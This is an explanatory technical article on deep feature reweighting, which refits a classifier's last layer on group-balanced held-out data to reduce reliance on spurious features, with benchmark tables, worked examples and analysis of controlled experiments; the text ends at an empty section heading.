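# Last-layer retraining on balanced data as evidence that shortcut-reliant classifiers have already learned robust features

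## Shortcuts, worst-group accuracy and the three benchmarks

Last-layer retraining is a method for repairing a neural-network classifier that relies on a misleading cue in its training data. It keeps almost the whole network fixed and refits only the final layer, on a small dataset in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried this on networks that did badly on examples where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. They concluded that the networks had learned the right features but weighted them badly. If they are right, much of the trouble with such cues comes from one small layer that takes little compute to retrain.

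Such cues are common. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. They also note that most "butterfly" photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, include flowers.

### Waterbirds

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to say whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature because it determines the label. The background only correlates with the label in training, which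 makes it a spurious feature, or shortcut.

Ordinary training is known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how wrong the network is on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The network can lower the average loss by using either the bird or the background, and nothing in the formula favours the bird.

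A group is the set of examples that have the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The training set has 3498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1057 waterbirds on water. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, in which relying on the background gives the wrong label.

The 2022 paper by Kirichenko and colleagues attaches these numbers to the wrong groups. It lists waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land, with sizes 3498, 184, 56 and 1057, which would make landbirds on water the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, describe the 56 images as waterbirds on land, and the group counts in Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, agree with them. Both versions satisfy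 the 95% rule, so it can't show which is right. The list appears to have been reversed, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the same two sizes still belong to the majority groups and the other two to the minority groups.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest test accuracy of any group. Mean accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that there would be enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. An unweighted average over the test set would therefore not reflect the mix of groups in the training data.

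A classifier that used only the background would get both majority groups right and both minority groups wrong, giving it a mean accuracy of 95% and a WGA of zero. Real networks do better, but the gap between mean accuracy and WGA is still wide. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ERM and standard settings that reached 97.3% mean accuracy and 60.0% WGA.

### Two causes of the same failure

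*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) writes a classifier of this sort as $m = h \circ e$. The feature extractor $e$ is every layer before the last, and it turns an image $x$ into a vector $z = e(x)$, the embedding. The last layer $h$ is linear. With two classes, it amounts to computing a score $w \cdot z + b$ and predicting "waterbird" when the score is positive.

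Suppose, for simplicity, that the embedding held two numbers: $z_1$, which is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $z_2$, which is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. With $b = 0$ and positive weights, a waterbird on land scores $w_1 - w_2$, so the network misclassifies it whenever $w_2 > w_1$. The embedding fully captures the core feature, but the last layer gives it too little weight. A new last layer with $w_1 > 0$ and $w_2 = 0$ would classify every image correctly.

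Now suppose that the feature extractor outputs only $z_2$, so the embedding lacks the core feature. A waterbird on land and a landbird on land then have identical embeddings, and no last layer can tell them apart. The only remedy is to change the feature extractor.

WGA alone can't distinguish these cases, because both networks fail on the same images. Real embeddings fall somewhere in between. The core feature may be weakly encoded, or present only in a form that takes a nonlinear function to extract. The practical question is therefore how well the best linear layer could do on the embeddings that ERM produces.

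### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds and two other benchmarks. When a fourth is used, it is usually CivilComments. Hill and colleagues give the full group counts.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Share of training set | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
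| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 34,597 |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 6,655 |
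| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 40,496 |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 886 |
| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 39,930 |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 1,148 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 74,780 |
| | not toxic | identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 43,778 |
| | toxic | no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 6,455 |
| | toxic | identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 8,769 |

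CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from any other colour. Gender is the shortcut, because 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Blond men make up about 1% of all images. But 98% of the men and 76% of the women aren't blond, so predicting from gender alone is no more accurate than always answering "not blond", which scores about 85%. Blond men are hard to classify partly because of their gender and partly because blond is the rare label.

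CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so each one accounts for more than half a percentage point of that group's accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.3 points for their best worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 1.1 on Waterbirds and 1.4 on MultiNLI. A gap of a point or two between methods on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

MultiNLI is a text benchmark of sentence pairs. The classifier must predict whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). People often used negation when writing the contradicting sentences, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence became a shortcut to "contradiction". Of the training pairs with one of these words, 76% are contradictions, while only 1521 are entailments and 1992 are neutral.

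Negation is a much weaker shortcut than the background in Waterbirds. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, and a classifier that used only the presence of such a word could get at most 38% right, barely better than guessing among three labels. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had a mean accuracy of 82.5%, so it must have learned a good deal besides negation. On Waterbirds, a network could in principle reach 95% without learning anything about birds, so finding the core feature in its embedding is more surprising.

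The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not. The spurious feature is any mention of an identity such as a gender, race or religion. Of the comments with such a mention, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. None of the dataset's groups is tiny. Hill and colleagues warn that another version of the dataset, also in circulation, keeps the identities separate instead of merging them into one feature, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. They also note that some Waterbirds labels are known to be wrong.

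### Group DRO, the yardstick

To judge a repaired last layer one needs to know what a network can do when all of its layers train against the shortcut. The usual reference is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it. It replaces the average in ERM with a maximum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

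where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales all the weights so that they sum to one, and then updates the network, multiplying each example's contribution by the weight of its group. The pressure thus moves to whichever group is doing worst at the time. The method needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time.

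Group DRO did not work reliably on its own. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups, including the worst, and leaves the new objective almost nothing to reduce. With standard settings on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both ended at 41.1% WGA. Sagawa and colleagues got the benefit only when they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping early or by penalizing large parameters far more heavily than usual. The heavier penalty raised Group DRO's WGA on CelebA to 86.7%. They also tried adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ a constant to tune, because small groups have the largest gap between training and test accuracy.

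Izmailov and colleagues note that researchers often treat Group DRO as an oracle, or as an upper bound on WGA. This is reasonable because Group DRO uses the group labels of the whole training set and can change any layer, but its result depends on tuning, and no theorem shows that other methods can't score higher. Still, if an ERM network with a new last layer comes close to Group DRO's WGA, its embeddings must already have contained nearly all the information needed to reach that accuracy.

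### Opinion before 2022

The best-known evidence at the time suggested that networks ignore core features when an easier cue is available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained four standard image networks on images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the label. Scrambling the digits after training reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling the vehicles had no effect, even though a network that saw only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. They called this complete reliance on the simpler feature extreme simplicity bias.

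In a second experiment, on artificial numerical data, a classifier could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple feature and 100% using the complex ones. The networks used the simple feature anyway and reached only about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature from the data, the same networks learned the complex features perfectly.

The scrambling test measures only what reaches the network's output. A network would have behaved the same way if its embedding had fully represented the vehicle but its last layer had given that information no weight. Shah and colleagues did prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the complex feature barely change from their starting values, but the proof covers only one very simple artificial dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later observed that work on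 extreme simplicity bias had relied on semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on coloured, textured shapes, then froze them and fitted a linear classifier to their layers to see which properties it could recover. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the linear classifier recovered colour almost perfectly but shape much less accurately. In some layers, it recovered shape less accurately than it did from an untrained network.

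A further test used strings of zeros and ones with two features: an easy one that a linear function could read and a hard one that needed a nonlinear function. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network preferred the easy one even when the easy one matched only 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. This supports the absent-feature explanation more strongly than the scrambling test does, though it comes from small networks and 256 training examples. Hermann and Lampinen also noted that features the network doesn't use often remain partly recoverable.

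Other results suggested the opposite. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), Kang and colleagues studied datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Ordinary sampling, with no correction for the imbalance, produced the best representations, and retraining only the classifier on class-balanced samples then fixed the decision boundaries. However, they studied rare classes rather than shortcuts.

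The closest forerunner to the method of Kirichenko and colleagues came from work on minority groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that ERM's worst-group error stayed near or above 50% on CelebA and Waterbirds however large they made the model. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, replied that large models could do well on the worst group if corrected after training, either by shifting the decision threshold or by retraining the classification layer on the learned embeddings. They retrained the layer on a subset of the training data, which the network had already seen, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues used data it had not seen.

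## How the last layer is refitted on balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues named their procedure deep feature reweighting (DFR). It fits a new last layer on a reweighting set, in which every group must be equally common. In the version they recommend, this set comes from the validation data.

### The steps

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, imbalanced training set, without group labels. For the image benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues started from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had already learned to classify ImageNet. They trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. For the text benchmarks they started from BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and trained it for five.
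2. Discard the last layer, run each validation and test example through the rest of the network once, and store the embeddings. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2048 numbers.
3. Standardize the embeddings. For each of the 2048 positions, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, calculating both on the reweighting data.
4. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this leaves about 500 images. In MultiNLI's validation set the smallest group (entailments with a negation word) has 613 of the 82,462 pairs, so the balanced subset has six groups of 613, or 3,678 pairs.
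5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the balanced subset. This is the new last layer.
6. To choose the strength of the penalty, fit on one half of the validation set with each of seven strengths, measure WGA on the other half, and keep the strength that does best.
7. Using that strength, draw ten different balanced subsets from the whole validation set, fit a layer to each, and average the ten sets of weights.

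With two classes, labelled $y_i = \pm 1$, and standardized embeddings $\tilde z_i$, the fit in step 5 solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \|w\|_1 \;+\; C\sum_{i}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\,(w\cdot \tilde z_i+b)}\right)$$

The logarithm is close to zero when the score $w\cdot\tilde z_i+b$ is large and has the right sign, and it grows steadily as the score moves to the wrong side. The penalty $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The constant $C$ sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty, so a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues tried values from 1 down to 0.01.

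The refit uses an L1 penalty because Waterbirds provides only about 500 examples for fitting 2048 weights. A linear layer with more weights than examples can usually fit the labels perfectly, but some of the patterns it fits will be coincidences. The penalty increases by the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a feature that barely improves the fit gets a weight of exactly zero. The embeddings need to be standardized because a feature that varies on a small scale would otherwise need a large weight to have any effect, and so would be penalized more.

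Averaging the weights in step 7 still produces a single linear layer. The score is linear in the weights, so averaging the ten sets of weights gives the same result as averaging the ten scores. Averaging reduces the variation caused by which examples were drawn from the larger groups, but all ten subsets contain the same examples of the smallest group, so it can't correct for those examples being unrepresentative.

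### A worked example with two features

A small model shows what the refit can and can't repair. Let the label $y$ and the shortcut $a$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, both values equally often, and let them agree in 95% of the training examples, as in Waterbirds. The embedding has two numbers:

$$z_1 = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = a + \varepsilon_2$$

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for the core reading $z_1$ and 0.25 for the shortcut reading $z_2$, so the shortcut reading is less noisy. Least squares can stand in for the network's original last layer because its weights can be found by solving two linear equations. Logistic regression has no such formula and would give somewhat different weights.

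The averages that least squares needs are $E[z_1^2]=2$, $E[z_2^2]=1.25$, $E[z_1y]=1$ and $E[z_1z_2]=E[z_2y]=0.95-0.05=0.9$. The equations are

$$2w_1+0.9\,w_2=1, \qquad 0.9\,w_1+1.25\,w_2=0.9$$

and the solution is $w_1=0.44/1.69\approx0.26$ and $w_2=0.90/1.69\approx0.53$. The shortcut gets twice the weight of the core feature.

For a minority example, the shortcut favours the wrong label. The classifier's score, counted as positive when it favours the correct label, is normally distributed with mean $w_1-w_2\approx-0.27$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w_1^2+0.25\,w_2^2}\approx0.37$. The classifier is right when this score is above zero, which happens about 23% of the time. For a majority example, the mean is $w_1+w_2\approx0.79$ and the accuracy is about 98%.

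In a balanced reweighting set, $y$ and $a$ agree half the time, so both 0.9s become zero. The equations reduce to $2w_1=1$ and $1.25\,w_2=0$, so the weights are 0.5 and 0. Accuracy in every group is then the probability that noise of variance 1 doesn't reverse the sign of a signal of size 1, which is about 84%. The table adds a second version of the example, in which the core reading has as little noise as the shortcut reading.

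| Variance of core noise | Data for the last layer | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | training mix | 0.26 | 0.53 | 23% | 98% | 95% |
| 1 | balanced | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | training mix | 0.58 | 0.30 | 81% | >99% | 99% |
| 0.25 | balanced | 0.80 | 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Noise in the core reading limits how much worst-group accuracy retraining can recover. When the noise has variance 1, no rule can exceed 84% accuracy in its worst group. On balanced data the shortcut reading carries no information about the label, so the best possible average accuracy is what the core reading alone allows, and worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average. A larger balanced dataset, a better penalty or a better fitting method wouldn't raise this limit, but a feature extractor that gave a less noisy reading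 of the core feature would.

The WGA of a linear classifier fitted to frozen embeddings on balanced data (the decoded accuracy) indicates how clearly the embedding represents the core feature, and Izmailov and colleagues use DFR to measure this. WGA before the refit is a poor guide to decoded accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network with eight combinations of settings, and its WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the refit but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The network that started lowest finished at 88.0%, and the one that started highest finished at 89.5%.

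Mean accuracy in the example falls because the refitted layer no longer relies on a cue that is right 95% of the time in the training mix. Mean accuracy also falls in real networks, though by less. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, and only from 82.8% to 82.1% on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is weak.

### The penalty, the averaging and the frozen layers

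Kirichenko and colleagues found that removing the L1 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The Waterbirds drop is far larger than the variation between runs, which was under half a point. The CelebA drop is about two standard deviations, or about four portraits out of 180 if blond men are the worst group.

Even without the penalty, the refit had a much higher WGA than the original last layer, which reached 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than the penalty. The need for the penalty also depends on the amount of data. The same team switched to an untuned penalty on squared weights for a test on nine broad classes of ImageNet, where they had tens of thousands of images for the refit.

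Averaging matters most on CelebA, where a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%. Averaging five gave 87.8%, so three fits would probably have done as well as ten, at least on this benchmark.

Refitting more of the network did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues reset different numbers of layers and trained them from scratch on balanced validation data:

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
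|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The bottom row is unsurprising because a few hundred photographs are too few to train a large network to recognize birds from scratch. The middle rows are more informative because replacing the later layers should have raised WGA if ERM had damaged them, but WGA stayed the same or fell. This is only weak evidence that those layers were fine, though, since a small reweighting set may be unable to train a whole block well.

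### Why the reweighting data must be new to the network

The training set also contains minority examples, so the new layer could be fitted on a balanced subset of it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared this with their usual refit on validation data.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
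| Refit on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Refit on held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Refitting on held-out data did better than refitting on training data every time, and on CivilComments the refit on training data helped little. Sample size could explain some of the gap on Waterbirds, where the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. A balanced subset therefore has 224 images, less than half as many as the validation data provide. But sample size can't explain the gap on MultiNLI, where the smallest group has 1,521 pairs in the training set and 613 in the validation set. There, the refit on training data used 2.5 times as many examples and still scored 3.2 points lower. It also had an extra setting to tune, a separate weight for each class.

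The likely cause is memorization. A large network usually ends up fitting its minority examples too, even though the shortcut gets them wrong. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, infer from this that the network must have memorized them. The embeddings of these examples then partly reflect peculiarities of individual images, which helps only on those images.

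Adding a third number, $z_3$, to the embedding in the worked example shows how this misleads a new layer. Suppose $z_3$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 0.25 for minority examples from the training set, as if the network had memorized their labels, and only the noise for every other example, including all new ones. Least squares on a balanced subset of the training data then gives weights of 0.35 to the core reading, 0.24 to the shortcut and 0.59 to $z_3$.

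The refitted layer gives the shortcut weight again, although the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time in this subset. The layer can fit the minority examples with the answers stored in $z_3$, so it can use the shortcut to fit the majority examples. On new data $z_3$ is noise, so accuracy is about 60% in the minority groups and 89% in the majority groups. Fitting on held-out examples gives $z_3$ and the shortcut no weight, and accuracy is 84% in every group, as before.

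Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to a distribution shift that occurs only if the feature extractor has trained on the minority examples in the reweighting set. The new layer then trains on minority embeddings that are distributed differently from those in the test set. As this explanation predicts, in a two-dimensional projection of the Waterbirds embeddings, the minority groups shift between the reweighting set and the test set when the reweighting examples come from the training data, but not when they are held out.

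A better test is to remove the minority groups from the first stage of training and bring them back for the refit, so that the reweighting set still comes from the training data but its minority examples are new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this, WGA rose from the ordinary refit's 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments and from 71.5% to 73.0% on MultiNLI. The feature extractors had trained on less data, so the improvement is hard to explain except by memorization of the minority examples in the ordinary setup. Kirichenko and colleagues claim that this variant beats the ordinary refit on training data on every benchmark, but on Waterbirds they report 89.9% against 90.2%, which is a tie.

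Nguyen and colleagues worked on the same idea at the same time. They split the training set, trained the feature extractor by ERM on one part without group labels, and refitted the last layer on the other part using Group DRO. In their Waterbirds experiment, they used 30% of the training data for the refit. They report that independent splits were crucial to the result. They also show a two-dimensional map of Waterbirds embeddings in which minority examples look better separated from the majority when the network hasn't seen them. Such maps can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. The method is of practical interest because the held-out data can come from the training set.

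### Differences from earlier classifier retraining

*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, by Kang and colleagues, describes two methods that resemble DFR. Classifier re-training (cRT) resets the last layer and trains it for ten epochs on the training data, sampling each class equally often. Learnable weight scaling (LWS) keeps the old last layer and learns one multiplier per class. Kirichenko and colleagues tested both methods, and versions between cRT and DFR, on Waterbirds and CelebA.

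| Method | Balance | Data | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWS | classes, by repeated sampling | training | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| cRT | classes, by repeated sampling | training | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | groups, by repeated sampling | training | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | groups, by repeated sampling | validation | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| DFR | groups, by subsampling | training | 90.2% | 80.7% |
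| DFR | groups, by subsampling | validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Balancing the classes does little to reduce reliance on a shortcut. Drawing the two kinds of bird in Waterbirds equally often still leaves 95% of each on its usual background, so the background still predicts the label. Learnable weight scaling (LWS) is also limited because it multiplies all of a class's weights by the same number. It therefore can't change the ratio between the core weight and the shortcut weight, which is what needs to change.

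Researchers still use the approach for rare classes, the problem Kang and colleagues were addressing. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that a balanced refit improves accuracy on these classes even when the first stage of training has already corrected for class frequencies.

In the original long-tail results, rescaling the old classifier worked best. Nguyen and colleagues find this puzzling because they would expect retraining, which makes more use of the data, to work better. They suspect memorization here too, because the retraining used examples the network had already seen.

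The lower half of the table is harder to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude from it that subsampling the large groups is better than drawing repeatedly from the small ones, but the versions with repeated sampling also used a different optimizer, no L1 penalty and no averaging.

The penalty ablation is a fairer comparison because it removes one of these differences. On CelebA, DFR without its penalty scored 86.0%, against 67.7% for repeated sampling on the same validation data, so subsampling probably still has an advantage there. On Waterbirds, the unpenalized version scored 87.7%, slightly below the 89.2% for repeated sampling. The Waterbirds validation set is already fairly well balanced, as the paper notes, so there is less imbalance for subsampling to correct.

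Menon and colleagues came closer to DFR, because they subsampled the dominant groups before retraining the classifier, though they did this on training data. Their threshold correction uses a separate decision threshold, chosen on a validation set, for each value of the spurious feature. Unlike DFR, it requires knowing whether the background of each new photograph is land or water.

In the worked example with the noisier core reading, the best pair of thresholds cancels the shortcut's average contribution to the score and raises minority-group accuracy from 23% to about 76%. This is below the refit's 84% because the score still contains the noise in the shortcut reading.

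### The cost in time and labels

Once the embeddings are stored, only a logistic regression remains to be fitted. Kirichenko and colleagues report that refitting the last layer on 1.2 million ImageNet images with altered textures took minutes on a single GPU. Group DRO must retrain the whole network for every combination of settings tried. With DFR, only the penalty strength needs tuning, and each trial requires just a small regression.

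Refitting the last layer requires more group labels than the size of the balanced subset suggests, because the labels have to cover the whole pool from which the subset is drawn. The first stage needs no group labels, and Kirichenko and colleagues describe the reweighting set as typically much smaller than the training set. But MultiNLI's validation set is 40% as large as its training set, and the refit uses fewer than 5% of the validation pairs at a time. Labelling those pairs takes little effort because negation words can be detected automatically. It takes more when a person has to look at each example. In the CelebA training set, only about one blond portrait in 17 shows a man, so collecting 100 blond men from similar data would mean checking the gender in some 1,700 blond portraits.

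Kirichenko and colleagues reply that almost every competing method also uses group labels on the validation set, if only to choose its settings. They argue that someone who has such labels should use them to fit a better model. This is fair as a comparison between methods, but it doesn't help someone who has no group labels or doesn't know what the shortcut is, because a reweighting set can only balance groups that somebody has defined.

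## Recovering the core feature from networks that ignore it

A refitted last layer can only use what the embedding already contains, so the benchmark gains suggest that shortcut-reliant networks represent the core feature too. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly in controlled experiments. They removed the shortcut from the test images and made it so reliable in training that some networks could fit the data without learning anything else.

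### Birds without backgrounds

The first experiment tested Waterbirds classifiers on birds cut out and placed on plain grey. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on each of three versions of the training set, in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. For the 50% version, they swapped the backgrounds of as few images as possible. For the 100% version, they dropped the 240 images whose backgrounds didn't match. They trained a fourth network only on birds against grey. They did not retrain the last layer of any network before testing.

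They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. The shortcut-free test images showed scenery with no birds. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) for both tasks.

| Training images | Name the bird: normal photos | Name the bird: bird alone | Name the background: normal photos | Name the background: scenery alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
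| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% | 36.1% | 92.7% |
| Core feature only | 75.2% | 95.5% | 91.8% | 92.4% |

As the match rose from 50% to 100%, WGA on normal photographs fell by more than 50 points, while WGA on birds alone on grey stayed within a point of 94%. The network trained at 100% had a WGA below 50% on normal photographs, yet it classified birds on grey almost as well as the network trained only on those images.

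The worked example with two features behaves the same way. Blanking the background is equivalent to setting the shortcut reading $z_2$ to zero, which leaves a score of $w_1 z_1$. The sign of that score is right 84% of the time for any positive $w_1$, the same as for the balanced refit. So removing the shortcut from the image should give similar results to removing it from the last layer. The Waterbirds results are roughly similar, at 93.7% on birds alone and 92.9% after a refit, although the two networks were trained with different settings.

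The comparison makes the networks look slightly better than they are, because birds on grey are easier to classify. Even the network trained on balanced data, where the background did not predict the label, gained nearly three points when the background was removed. More surprisingly, the network trained on grey-background birds (bottom row of the table) scored only 75.2% on normal photographs, about the same as the 95% network, although its training data had never paired a landscape with a label. A low WGA on normal photographs therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the shortcut, since unfamiliar backgrounds can have a similar effect.

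In the reversed task, where the background was the label, the network relied on the bird instead, and its WGA fell just as far. This is evidence against the common assumption that image networks have a built-in preference for backgrounds. For a pretrained ResNet-50, neither feature seems much harder to learn than the other, so Waterbirds is a fairly mild test of whether networks neglect difficult features. ImageNet also includes many kinds of bird, so pretraining may account for much of the 100% network's ability to classify birds on a grey background.

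### How the two features combine

Kirichenko and colleagues then looked at the logits, the raw class scores that the last layer outputs. For each test image they had the normal photograph, the bird alone and the scenery alone, and they compared the logits that one network gave to the three versions. The logits for the two parts added up to roughly the logit for the whole:

$$s(\text{bird on background}) \approx s(\text{bird alone}) + s(\text{background alone})$$

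They call this logit additivity. The score in the worked example, $w_1z_1+w_2z_2$, has this form. On this account, when a network misclassifies a waterbird in a forest, the bird has still contributed its usual amount to the score, but the forest has contributed more in the other direction.

The evidence is a set of scatter plots for one class on one dataset, so it is more suggestive than precise. Additive scores also don't guarantee that the embedding separates the two features. If the bird and the background shift the embedding in overlapping directions, the scores still add, but a new last layer can't cancel the background without losing some of the bird signal, and only a refit can measure how much.

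A similar test on ImageNet suggests that the pattern extends beyond pasted birds to networks whose training data had no deliberately added shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ordinary ImageNet network and fitted a last layer for nine broad classes on 45,000 unaltered photographs. The resulting classifier was about 92% accurate on objects cut out against black but only 86% accurate on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Fitting the last layer on randomly pasted images instead improved accuracy on both kinds of picture and reduced how often the classifier named the class of the background rather than the object, from 14.8% to 11.2% of the pasted images.

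### Digits stacked on harder images

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller network (ResNet-20) on Dominoes from random weights, which removes the complication of pretraining. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST dataset and serves as the shortcut. The bottom half decides the label and comes in three versions: a handwritten 7 or 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). Shah and colleagues had used the last pairing to demonstrate extreme simplicity bias. The top digit matched the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of training images and in half of test images.

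At 100%, worst-group accuracy was zero, as expected from a network that uses only the digit. This agrees with the scrambling test by Shah and colleagues.

Blacking out the top half of the image is a less reliable test than using grey backgrounds. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network can treat an empty top half as a 1. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measured decoded accuracy by refitting the last layer on balanced held-out images. Their upper limit was the accuracy of a network trained and tested on images with the top half blacked out.

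When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, decoded accuracy came close to this limit on all three datasets, including cars and trucks. One likely reason is that a classifier using only the digit gets the other 1% or 5% wrong, and those errors keep the loss up until the network fits those images another way. The network could have memorized them, but that would not have helped the logistic regression classify new images.

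At 100% correlation, with no exceptions in the training data, decoded accuracy was still high on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion but poor on MNIST-CIFAR. High accuracy can mislead, though, because a network trained for one visual task usually picks up features that help with others. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this by training a network on the top digits alone and then refitting its last layer to classify the bottom halves. It reached 92.5% on the handwritten 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and only 61.4% on the vehicles.

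Compared with that baseline, only MNIST-MNIST shows that a network learned the core feature when a perfect shortcut was available. That network's decoded accuracy was about 99%, compared with 92.5% for the digit-only network. On the other two datasets, the networks trained with coats or cars in the picture did about as well as the network trained without them. Kirichenko and colleagues write that the embedding carries information about the harder feature even when the shortcut is perfect. On MNIST-Fashion, that information can be decoded from the embedding, but training on coats and dresses seems to have added nothing to it. On MNIST-CIFAR, little could be decoded, since guessing would already score 50%.

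### Coloured digits

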